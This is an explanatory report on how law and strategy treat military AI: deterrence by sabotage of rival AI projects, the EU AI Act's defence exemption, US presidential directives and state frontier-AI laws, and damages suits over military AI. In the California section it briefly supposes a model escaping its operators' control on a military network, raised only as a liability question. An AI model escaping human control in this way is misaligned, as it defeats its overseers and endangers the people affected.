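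It is harder to judge whether attacking a rival's AI project would work. Data centres, power lines and chip factories are difficult to protect, so a determined attacker could probably slow a project down. Stopping it would be harder if the owner had copied the model elsewhere or hidden some of its chips. The attacker might have to strike repeatedly, each time risking retaliation from a nuclear-armed state. Supporters of such attacks can answer that a delay may be enough if it leads the owner to negotiate, but the owner might also respond by hiding its next project better.

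### RAND's work on preventive attack

If a threat of sabotage fails to deter a rival, the state that made the threat has to carry it out. This would be a preventive attack, one that weakens an adversary before an expected conflict. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, writes in Kreps and colleagues that AI would lead to such an attack only if it gave leaders a motive and they also decided that force would work without unacceptable losses. People who warn about AI and war tend to focus on the motive.

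He doubts that China would necessarily have a motive to attack American data centres. It might let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy what they learned, and try to put it to use faster. Destroying their data centres would then be counterproductive. A state that already had AGI might also attack, to keep others from catching up.

Mueller describes three ways a government can avert an attack on its AI industry. It can protect the industry by hardening or hiding facilities and building spares. This costs a lot at the outset and may slow the very research it protects, and an attacker can still look for the weakest point. It can threaten retaliation using forces it already has, but the threat is weak if the government cannot tell who carried out a cyberattack or an assassination. It can also reassure its rival by sharing information or technology, so that the rival sees leaving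 the industry alone as better than attacking it.

The first two options work against MAIM. Better-protected data centres are harder to sabotage, and a credible promise to retaliate makes rivals reluctant to try. A government that uses either option to protect its own laboratories therefore weakens the threat that is supposed to restrain it. Only reassurance reduces both the fear of a hostile breakthrough and the temptation to attack, but it is also the option least like the nuclear model MAIM borrows from.

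MAIM is also in tension with Fearon's argument. A nuclear-armed state has less reason to risk a war to stop a superintelligent rival if it would remain safe from conquest by that rival. If it would not, it has a strong motive for sabotage but also faces a serious danger that the victim will respond with nuclear weapons.

### Where the nuclear cap stops

The Cold War is a better guide to how governments behave under uncertainty than to which weapons they can count or ban. American analysts filled gaps in their knowledge with plausible but alarming guesses, and the gaps are larger with AI. A secure second-strike capability still has a stabilising effect, because AI seems unlikely to make it safe to invade a country with a large, well-hidden nuclear arsenal.

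But that protection covers only interests vital enough to justify a nuclear threat. Fearon expects AI to matter in fights over less vital territory, or against states without nuclear weapons. He gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which better targeting could help China disable American forces early. He guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, since attackers have to cross open ground under fire. Even so, nuclear weapons don't give the United States or China a reason to stop competing in drones, targeting and cyber operations.

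## What the EU AI Act leaves out, and why

If nuclear deterrence does not stop competition in military AI, limits would have to come from elsewhere, possibly from civilian law. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is probably the broadest AI law of any major economy. It bans some practices and imposes strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or police borders. But it does not apply to AI that armed forces buy and use only for military purposes. This exemption depends on what a system is used for, not who owns it, so the same software can become exempt or lose its exemption as its use changes.

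### Article 2(3), clause by clause

The exemption is in Article 2(3). The wording in *Article 2 Scope*, which includes the amendments of 2026, has three parts.

Under the first clause, the Act does not apply to areas outside Union law and does not affect the member states' powers over national security. The EU has only the powers that its members have given it by treaty, and this clause mostly restates that limit. The clause still applies when a government entrusts a national security task to a private company.

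The second part exempts AI systems that companies or authorities market, put into service or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It covers any kind of organisation and both modified and unmodified systems, but only "where and in so far" the purpose is exclusive, so one use of a system can be exempt while another is not. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain that the exemption depends on the purpose, not the organisation. A contractor that flies surveillance drones for an army is therefore exempt, but not everything a defence ministry does is exempt.

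The third part deals with systems that nobody has marketed or put into service in the EU. It is needed because the Act also covers foreign companies when the output of their systems is used in the EU. Suppose an American firm analyses satellite images on servers in Virginia and sends the results to the Polish army. Without this clause, the firm might have duties under the Act even though its software never enters the EU market. If it also sent the results to Poland's border guards for ordinary border control, the use would no longer be exclusively military and the Act could apply.

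The exemption gives the EU's own security agencies less protection. The European Commission considers the Act to cover the activities of Europol, the police agency, and Frontex, the border agency. The first part of the exemption protects the powers of member states, and these agencies belong to the Union.

### The reasons in Recital 24

In Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, legislators gave two reasons for exempting military and defence uses. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its articles and help courts interpret them. First, Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Second, the defence policies of the member states and the Union have their own treaty rules and are subject to public international law, which legislators considered the "more appropriate legal framework" (*Recital 24*,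 as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

The first reason is that the Act rests mainly on the EU's authority to harmonise its internal market, which is a weak basis for regulating how armies fight. It is a better basis for regulating the companies that sell to armies, since they trade in that market too. The EU has also set conditions on military technology it funds. For example, the European Defence Fund may not finance lethal autonomous weapons that would strike people without meaningful human control.

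The second reason applies better to the use of force than to other military uses of AI. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians and requires precautions, and every EU member has joined the treaty that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. But these rules don't require a manufacturer to keep a technical file, or let an outside regulator inspect a product before an army buys it. They also have little bearing on software that schedules repairs or ranks recruits.

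### How the exemption grew

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 exempted only systems for exclusively military purposes. Slovenia, which chaired the Council of the EU (the member governments) in the second half of that year, proposed a compromise that also exempted national security. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) quotes Slovenia's justification for excluding military uses, an argument about defence policy and international law that ended up almost word for word in Recital 24.

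ECNL also examined whether "military" and "defence" mean the same thing. The Treaty on European Union refers in one place to military implications "or those in the area of defence", and ECNL thought the "or" implied that the two could differ. The distinction matters because each extra term in the exemption can widen it. For instance, a civilian agency's system for protecting power stations from foreign hackers might count as defence without being military.

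In December 2022 the Council adopted a position that exempted AI systems used for military, defence or national security purposes, without the word "exclusively". The European Parliament's position of June 2023 kept a narrower exemption, for systems used exclusively for military purposes. The final text covers all three purposes, as in the Council's position, but keeps Parliament's requirement that the use be exclusive. The recital still opens without "exclusively", but an article prevails over a recital where the two conflict.

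Civil society's main worry was that police forces would use the national security exemption to get around the Act's bans, a fear that Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* attributes to human rights groups. The European Commission has partly addressed this by placing police work, including work against threats to public security, under the Act. But terrorism is both a crime and a threat to national security, so a government may still be able to classify counterterrorism work as national security and claim the exemption.

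### A drone camera that changes hands

Suppose a company makes software that picks out people and vehicles in drone video, and first sells it to an army for military use only. Neither the company nor the army has any duties under the Act.

The company then sells the same software to border police to spot people crossing the frontier. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation in May 2026, classify a system meant to detect or track people for border control as high-risk, wherever the drone or ship that carries it operates. This applies even if an officer checks every alert. A system meant only to find people in distress at sea is not high-risk under this heading, and neither is one that only prevents collisions. Software sold for both rescue and border control is high-risk. The guidance will not be binding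 even in final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The company is now the "provider" of a high-risk system. It must manage risks, check its training data, document the system, make human oversight possible, test accuracy and security, and complete a formal assessment before selling it. The draft calls for an outside body to do the assessment if the software also identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. The border police are the "deployer" and must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. EU product liability law governs who pays for any harm.

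None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for border control and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change Article 2(3).

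A system already on the market by then is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. Because border police are a public authority, both they and the company must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The date the first unit of a given type and model goes on the market counts for all later ones. If the company sells the border police one unit in November 2027, it can probably keep selling them identical units for another 32 months before the duties apply. A unit sold earlier to the army probably wouldn't count as the first, because the Act did not treat the software as high-risk while its only purpose was military. Most of the Act's bans, by contrast, have applied since 2 February 2025. The Omnibus added two more from 2 December 2026, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material.

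The army might instead lend the border police its own copies of the software, without the company ever dealing with them. The European Commission holds whoever uses a military system for a new purpose, even temporarily, responsible for its compliance with the Act. The border police would have to check that the software complies before using it, and make it comply if it does not. That could be difficult, because nobody was required to write the documents they would need.

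Article 25 may help them a little. Someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. Under the amended Act, the original provider must then supply technical documents, explain known failures and give access for testing, and it can be fined if it refuses. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. It is unclear whether the duty applies to a company that sold its system only to an army, since that sale was outside the Act. Even if it does, a contract for "military use only" might release the company. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

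*Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) discusses this kind of transfer. The Act legally covers the product from the first day of civilian use. The gap is mostly practical, because the police might have to prove the safety of a product whose test records are secret or do not exist.

A company that sells a dual-use product to civilian customers and the army from the start must meet the civilian requirements for it, although the army's own use remains exempt. The army may get a better-documented product as a result. But the company could avoid the assessment for the military version by developing it separately, and it has a reason to do so if the assessment costs more than maintaining two versions.

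In the reverse case, the company builds the software for border police and an army buys it later. The closing sentences of Recital 24 put this military use outside the Act even if nobody modifies the software (in the copy published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm). The company still has duties under the Act for the civilian product, but the army can switch off the activity logs or ignore the instructions on human oversight without breaching it.

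| What happens | Company's duties | User's duties | When high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| It sells only to an army | None | None | Never |
| It sells to border police | Provider's duties | Deployer's duties | 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 for systems already on the market |
| The army lends its copies to border police | Unsettled, perhaps a duty to cooperate | Police must verify compliance and probably take on the provider's duties | From 2 December 2027; any grace period is uncertain |
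| It sells one product to both | Provider's duties | Police: deployer's duties. Army: none | As for border police |
| An army buys the border product | Provider's duties continue for civilian sales | Army: none | Never for the army |

If the software also steered a civilian drone around obstacles, EU aviation rules, rather than most of the Act, would govern that function. The Omnibus requires the officials who write those rules to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

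### Companies that supply models to armies and to everyone else

The example involves one product with one main function, but armed forces also buy general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The Act has separate rules for these, which have applied since 2 August 2025. A company that markets such a model in the EU must document it, give information about it to firms that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

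The defence exemption covers these models less clearly than it covers finished products. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is something people can use, such as a chatbot or planning tool built on the model. The military clause in *Article 2 Scope* mentions only "AI systems", while the exemptions for scientific research and for testing before sale cover "AI systems or AI models". A lawyer could reasonably conclude that legislators deliberately left models out of the military exemption.

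The military exemption makes little difference to a company that sells the same model to the public and to an army. Its duties arise from the public sale, and the military contract doesn't cancel them. The army's planning tool remains exempt even though the model inside it is regulated.

It is harder to say whether the Act applies if the company trains a model only for an army. Read literally, the Act still applies if the model can do many kinds of tasks and the company supplies it on the EU market. But it would be odd to exempt a weapon and regulate the model that runs it, and the first part of Article 2(3) may leave the whole matter to the member states. The text better supports the literal reading, but EU officials would very likely face a court challenge if they enforced it against an army's supplier.

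The Act also does not clearly settle whether a company must report a serious incident that happens during an exempt use, or how much detail it would have to give. Suppose a powerful commercial model fails during a secret military exercise and someone dies. The company has a duty to report serious incidents involving the model, but this one happened during an exempt use. A government could invoke Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a member state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

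Inspections could lead to the same conflict. The European Union has given its AI Office power over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office's staff may enter business premises and copy records. A company that keeps its civilian and military work on the same servers might have to separate them before an inspection.

Under the European Commission draft, a provider that presents a system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, is treated as intending those uses too. A sentence excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes them. A company that advertises the same assistant to soldiers and border guards therefore can't rely on the defence exemption to keep the assistant outside the Act.

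### What the Court of Justice has decided

In two judgments on 6 October 2020, the Court of Justice rejected governments' argument that measures taken for national security are outside EU law altogether. *Privacy International* concerned British rules that made telecommunications companies hand over bulk data to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian rules that made companies store data about their customers' communications. The Court accepted that states define their own essential security interests, but held that a national security purpose "cannot render EU law inapplicable", as quoted in the European Commission guidelines.

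EU privacy rules applied because the governments had placed duties on private companies. Vogiatzoglou notes in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that those rules do not cover a state that acts without involving any private company. However, the Court allows a state that faces a serious and genuine threat to national security to order general storage of communications data for a limited time, subject to independent review.

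The Court has also limited national security to countering activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism. Road safety and the organisation of the courts fall outside that definition, so a government could not exempt traffic cameras from the AI Act just by calling them a security measure.

Lawyers disagree about how far these judgments affect the military exemption. According to the article's summary on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, the national security exemption contradicts earlier EU case law, and a later ruling could bring the two into line. The conflict is clearest for private companies. If an intelligence agency hires a firm to run live facial recognition, the European Commission treats the firm's work as outside the AI Act, even though the involvement of private companies helped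 bring the British and French rules within EU law in 2020.

The best reply is that the Court was interpreting different legislation. The privacy directive already covered telecommunications companies, and governments were trying to escape it. The AI Act itself exempts national security work by private companies, so there is no duty for a government to escape. The Court could set aside the exemption only if it found a conflict with the treaties or with fundamental rights. It could more easily interpret "exclusively" and "national security" narrowly, which would bring borderline uses under the Act but leave the core of the exemption intact.

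Those judgments also concerned surveillance rather than warfare. A closer comparison is *B.K. v Republika Slovenija* (2021), about a Slovenian soldier who wanted extra pay for guard duty. The Court held that EU working-time law can apply to soldiers' ordinary duties, but not to military operations or operational training. If the Court treated AI the same way, the Act might cover an army's payroll software but not its targeting software. But the working-time rules have no exemption as broad as the Act's Article 2(3), so the comparison may not persuade a judge.

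Other EU law can still apply where the AI Act does not. Writing on Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou points out that data-protection law covers AI systems that process the personal data of people in the EU. That law also excludes national security activities, but the Court has limited that exclusion. Data-protection law could help a traveller wrongly flagged by a camera at a European airport, but it offers little to someone filmed by a drone on a battlefield abroad.

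### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. The treaty binds governments rather than companies, and requires them to make sure that AI is used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

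The defence exclusion in the Council of Europe's AI convention is broader than the AI Act's. It covers all matters relating to national defence, does not require that the purpose be exclusively military, and includes no rule for dual-use products. This follows from the Council's founding statute of 1949, which keeps national defence outside the organisation's work.

The convention treats national security differently. A government need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that the government respects international law, including human rights obligations, and its own democratic institutions. Article 2(3) of the AI Act contains no such condition. But the convention doesn't give a government's suppliers a list of required product tests and documents.

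In the drone example, a government that had ratified the convention would have to ensure that its border police used the software consistently with human rights, unless it claimed national security was at stake. The company would have no duties until national law created some. If the army used the same software for national defence, the convention would not apply. The older European Convention on Human Rights could still apply, because it has no general exemption for armed forces, although the Strasbourg court has limited its reach during active fighting abroad.

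## How US executive orders and laws treat defence uses

The EU wrote its defence exemption into one broad AI law. The United States has no comparable federal law, so most rules for the government's own AI are instructions from the president to the agencies. The best-known form is the executive order, which gets its force from the Constitution or from powers Congress has given the president. Courts can strike down an order that exceeds that authority. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of steel mills to keep a strike from interrupting weapons production, and the Supreme Court held that he had no power to do so.

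A new president can revoke executive orders on the first day in office. Individuals can rarely enforce them in court, because most end with a standard clause saying that they create no rights against the United States. If a president ordered the Pentagon to test an AI system and the Pentagon failed to do so, a soldier injured by the system could not sue over the violation of the order itself. Presidential memoranda, which contain most of the rules on military AI, have the same weaknesses.

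### Biden's order and the separate memorandum

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, to require companies developing the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Most of its other instructions were for civilian agencies. Section 4.8 left military and intelligence uses to a separate memorandum.

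A year later, Biden signed that memorandum, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. In it, he told agencies to adopt AI quickly, or risk losing ground to competitors, and to protect civil liberties as they did so. The detailed limits were in the White House's accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024).

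The framework banned nine kinds of use. Most of the bans protected people from surveillance or discrimination, for example by forbidding agencies to track someone solely for exercising constitutional rights. Two bans dealt directly with fighting. Agencies could not use AI to estimate the civilian casualties of a strike without rigorous testing and trained staff responsible for the estimate, and they could not remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

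A second list covered "high-impact" uses, which were allowed under conditions. It included identifying people in real time from their faces or other physical traits for military action, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, and releasing malicious software that could rewrite itself without human oversight. Before such a use, an agency had to assess the risks and test the system in realistic conditions. The agency was not supposed to use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. An independent reviewer also had to evaluate the system, but only "to the extent practicable", and the framework allowed waivers. Autonomous weapons stayed under the Pentagon's own directive.

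Agencies had 180 days to start following these practices, which took them to 22 April 2025. By then Biden had left office.

### What replaced it

President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the goal and directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order. That order had called for NSM-25, but NSM-25 was a separate document, so the revocation did not cancel it. It formally stayed in force for another 16 months.

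On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That guidance almost certainly includes the framework, because agencies wrote it to carry out NSM-25. If agencies kept to the framework's timetable, its practices for high-impact uses were mandatory for about 13 months.

| Subject | 2024 framework | Public text of NSPM-11 |
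|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A human must take part in critical actions | No mention |
| Civilian casualty estimates | AI needs rigorous testing and trained overseers | No specific rule |
| Testing | Realistic tests before any high-impact use | Rigorous testing for all systems; officials had 120 days to propose standard methods |
| Surveillance | No tracking of people solely for exercising their rights | No "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance |
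| Responsibility | Agencies must name accountable people | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable |

Congress stated a policy of human control over nuclear weapons in a defence authorisation act, so the missing rule on these weapons does not mean that the United States now lets AI launch them. A classified annex to NSPM-11 may also add limits. But the general ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, since such surveillance is already illegal, whereas the 2024 rule on casualty estimates set out what officers had to do before relying on an estimate.

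Trump also ordered the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, to issue a policy on AI in national security systems by 3 September 2026. The policy was supposed to be as consistent with the civilian rules as the two bodies considered appropriate, so it could bring back most of the 2024 practices or very few, depending on how broadly they read "appropriate". The White House had said in 2024 that either OMB's civilian rules or the framework would govern every federal use of AI. Trump removed the framework up to 90 days before anything had to replace it, which left agencies with his general principles and their own policies.

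Outside observers judge the change against different baselines. The privacy advocacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), objects to the loss of Biden's guardrails and accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, compares the new directives with Trump's own first year and sees a more careful approach. The two therefore disagree less than they seem to.

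Klare is also referring to Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed three days before NSPM-11. The Congressional Research Service describes it as expanding voluntary national security oversight of the most advanced models without requiring a licence or approval before release. Security agencies therefore gained a larger role in overseeing civilian AI, without civilian agencies gaining any new say over military AI.

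### What counts as a national security system

Whether OMB's civilian rules apply to a particular AI tool depends on a definition that Congress wrote for computer security. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*, a national security system is an information system that an agency or its contractor uses and that meets at least one of six tests. It may involve:

- intelligence activities
- code-making or code-breaking for national security
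- command and control of military forces
- equipment that is an integral part of a weapon
- work critical to the direct fulfilment of a military or intelligence mission
- information that the government keeps classified at all times for defence or foreign policy reasons

The definition of a national security system covers software that recognises targets aboard an attack drone, because it is part of a weapon, but not an ordinary army payroll program that uses AI to find mistakes in soldiers' pay. Congress excluded routine payroll, finance, logistics and personnel software, but only from the fifth test. The same payroll program would therefore be a national security system if the army ran it for a secret unit and kept it classified at all times.

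OMB used this definition to limit the scope of its two main AI memoranda of April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, requires agencies to follow minimum safety practices for high-impact AI and to stop using a system if they cannot adequately reduce its risks. High-impact AI includes systems that serve as the main basis for decisions with a significant effect on human life. A targeting system would meet that description, but M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) sets rules for buying AI, such as a ban on suppliers using an agency's private data to train commercial models without its consent. It also excludes national security systems and does not apply to the intelligence agencies.

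The exclusions also limit what outsiders can find out. Civilian agencies have to list their uses of AI every year, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) leaves out national security systems and anything within the intelligence agencies. A researcher can use the lists to look up how a veterans' hospital uses AI, but not which systems help to choose targets.

OMB's guidance excludes national security systems for a legal reason. When members of the public raised the issue during the Biden administration, OMB (2024) agreed that someone had to manage the risks of AI in these systems, but replied that the laws behind its guidance made it inappropriate to cover them. M-25-21 refers agencies to other policies, including the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI. The Pentagon wrote that strategy and can change it. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive a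 testing rule that exists only in Pentagon policy, but not one that Congress has passed.

The definition is broad but doesn't cover the whole department. It could cover some uses of a model and not others, including the model behind the Pentagon's chatbot service, GenAI.mil. OMB's rules probably apply when a clerk uses it to draft a job advertisement, which is routine office work, but they don't apply when a planner uses the same model inside a command system. The EU exemption also depends on use, but its test is whether the purpose is exclusively military, while the American test is what larger system the AI belongs to.

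### What the states require

With no broad federal law on AI safety, three states have passed laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also requires transparency reports and protects employees who report violations.

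New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to require much the same as California's law, but it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives 15 days. Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out that the Illinois law goes further than the other two by making large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Parts of it apply from January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

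California's law has no general exemption for companies that supply armed forces, but its definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. A company that sells the same model to the public and to the Air Force must still publish a safety framework and consider whether the model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. It need not assess the risk that the Air Force will lawfully use the model to plan a strike that kills hundreds of people. It is harder to say whether the exclusion covers a model that escapes its operators' control on a military network, because the government's use was lawful but the escape was unintended. Companies may also redact their published documents to protect national security.

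Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as substantially harmonised, so companies are likely to face similar questions in New York and Illinois.

Small size probably keeps more military AI out of these laws than any exemption does. A specialised program that recognises vehicles in drone video needs far less computing power to train than a frontier language model. Its maker could sell it to every branch of the armed forces without needing a safety framework under California law. The state laws therefore apply to military AI mostly when the Pentagon buys the large commercial models that everyone else uses.

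### Why states cannot regulate the Pentagon

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, and courts have held that states may not regulate the federal government's operations unless Congress clearly allows it. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a post office driver who had no Maryland driving licence, ruling that the state could not test a federal employee before he drove a mail truck. By the same reasoning, California could hardly require the Air Force to get state approval for a targeting system.

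The federal government's suppliers have less protection from state law. North Dakota once required out-of-state distillers to put special labels on liquor bound for military bases, to keep it out of the local market. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), a narrowly divided Supreme Court upheld the rule, although it could raise the armed forces' costs. The four justices in the leading opinion reasoned that the state regulated suppliers rather than the government itself, and did not treat the government worse than other customers.

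By that reasoning, a state can probably make an AI company publish a safety framework even if the company sells to the Pentagon. The state's legal position would be much weaker if its auditors demanded access to a classified system. A state law that singled out military suppliers would also be vulnerable. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Court unanimously struck down a workers' compensation law that applied only to people working for the federal government at a former nuclear weapons site.

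### Washington's attempt to displace state law

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order to limit states' authority to regulate AI and set a single national policy. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and threatened some of their federal broadband money. Trump argued that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. He was using international competition to justify looser rules on civilian products.

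An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though. Trump needs Congress or a court to do that, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Illinois passed its law after the order. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine now sees the three states' rules as a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in those states too.

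Displacing the state laws would change little for drones or targeting systems, which those laws barely cover, but it could matter more for language models. Under Hegseth's 30-day deadline for fielding new commercial models, the tests a company runs for its ordinary customers may be most of the testing a model gets before soldiers use it. If the state laws improve those tests, the armed forces benefit even though the laws don't apply to them.

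The administration's alternative is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Its auditor resembles the one Illinois requires, but a company that dismisses its auditor in Illinois breaks the law. The accord's commitments also cover only how companies run themselves, so they place no duty on the armed forces that use the models.

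### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

Other countries exclude military AI from their civilian rules in different ways, and South Korea's approach is closest to the EU's. Article 4 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, exempts AI developed and used only for defence or national security, and leaves a presidential decree to specify which systems qualify. The Act therefore still covers a product with both civilian and military customers.

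China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, need no defence exemption because Article 2 applies them only to services offered to the public in mainland China. It excludes organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so a PLA planning tool is not covered, and neither is a factory's internal chatbot. Article 54 of the Data Security Law of 2021 explicitly leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Foreigners can therefore learn almost nothing from China's published chatbot rules about how carefully the PLA tests its own systems.

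The United Kingdom has no general AI law, and so no defence exemption from one. Its regulators apply existing laws to AI, and some of these laws cover the armed forces. Section 26 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lets an organisation set aside many data protection duties for defence purposes, but only where the exemption is "required". The army would find it hard to argue that it needed the exemption for software that sorts job applications, but much easier for a system that tracks enemy fighters. Britain's exemption is therefore narrower than South Korea's, but the Act protects personal data and does not cover whether a weapon works.

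## Why damages claims rarely reach military AI or its makers

Even when no regulator checks a military AI system before soldiers use it, the threat of a lawsuit could give its maker a reason to be careful. Suppose the US Army is fighting abroad with an armed drone, and an American company supplied the software that recognises its targets. The software labels a convoy as enemy vehicles, an officer approves the strike, and the missile kills four American soldiers and six local civilians. The training data later turns out to have included few vehicles like those in the convoy.

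Both groups of families would almost certainly lose a suit against the US government. The soldiers' families have had a better chance against the company since April 2026, when the Supreme Court narrowed a defence that had protected contractors in war zones. The civilians' families could try a similar claim but would face more obstacles. These suits are for damages and are separate from any responsibility under the law of armed conflict.

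### Suing the government

Under sovereign immunity, people can sue a state only where it has consented. The United States consented to many negligence suits in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which makes it liable much as a private person would be. Claimants must prove fault, even for very dangerous activities. According to LSU Law Center's *The FTCA does not waive immunity for all torts*, judges generally dismiss claims over defective products.

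Congress attached exceptions to its consent, which the U.S. Code lists in *§ 2680. Exceptions*. Three of them apply to the convoy:

- claims over a "discretionary function", meaning a policy choice that officials were free to make, even if they abused that freedom
- claims arising from the armed forces' combatant activities "during time of war"
- claims arising in a foreign country

Either of the last two exceptions would defeat the civilians' claim, and the first probably would too. Showing that officials in Virginia had carelessly accepted the software would not help, because the Supreme Court held in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) that the foreign-country exception covers any injury suffered abroad, even if the mistake that caused it was made in the United States.

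The exception for discretionary functions does not protect officials who ignore a specific, mandatory rule, because they have no discretion to do so. The Supreme Court let a family's suit continue on that ground in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). The family said that officials had licensed a polio vaccine without receiving test data that the rules required. If the same drone software misfired at a test range in Nevada and killed a rancher, his family might win by showing that officers had skipped a compulsory test. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could weaken that claim in advance by waiving the testing requirement, which would leave officials free to skip the test.

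The closest real case to the convoy dates from July 1988, when the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Families sued the United States and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both claims. It treated the fighting in the Persian Gulf as a time of war, although Congress had not declared war. It also extended the combat exception to the manufacturers, reasoning that nobody owes a duty of care to people whom the armed forces deliberately fire on, even if the forces have misidentified them. The United States did agree in 1996 to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million, but as part of a settlement with Iran's government.

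Suing at home would not help the civilians' families either, because the International Court of Justice held in 2012 that states are immune in each other's courts for what their armed forces do in an armed conflict. The Army's own claims process probably would not help. Federal regulations in the eCFR lift the foreign-country bar for some claims that officials settle out of court, but they exclude claims arising from combat. Commanders can offer condolence payments, but families have no right to them.

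### The Feres rule

The soldiers' families would have no claim against the government even if the accident had happened in training at home. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that the government is not liable for injuries to service members that arise from "activity incident to service". The ruling covered three cases. One soldier had died in a barracks fire, which his family blamed partly on a defective heating plant. Another learned after his discharge that an army surgeon had left a 30-inch towel inside him. The third had died after what his family called negligent treatment by army doctors.

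Congress had written no such exception into the Act, and the justices admitted they had little to guide them. They reasoned that no private employer commands an army, and that a soldier's rights should not depend on the law of whichever state the army posts him to. They also pointed out that Congress had already provided compensation without the need for a lawsuit. In the third case, the widow stood to receive more than $22,000 in benefits, but could have won at most $15,000 under Illinois law.

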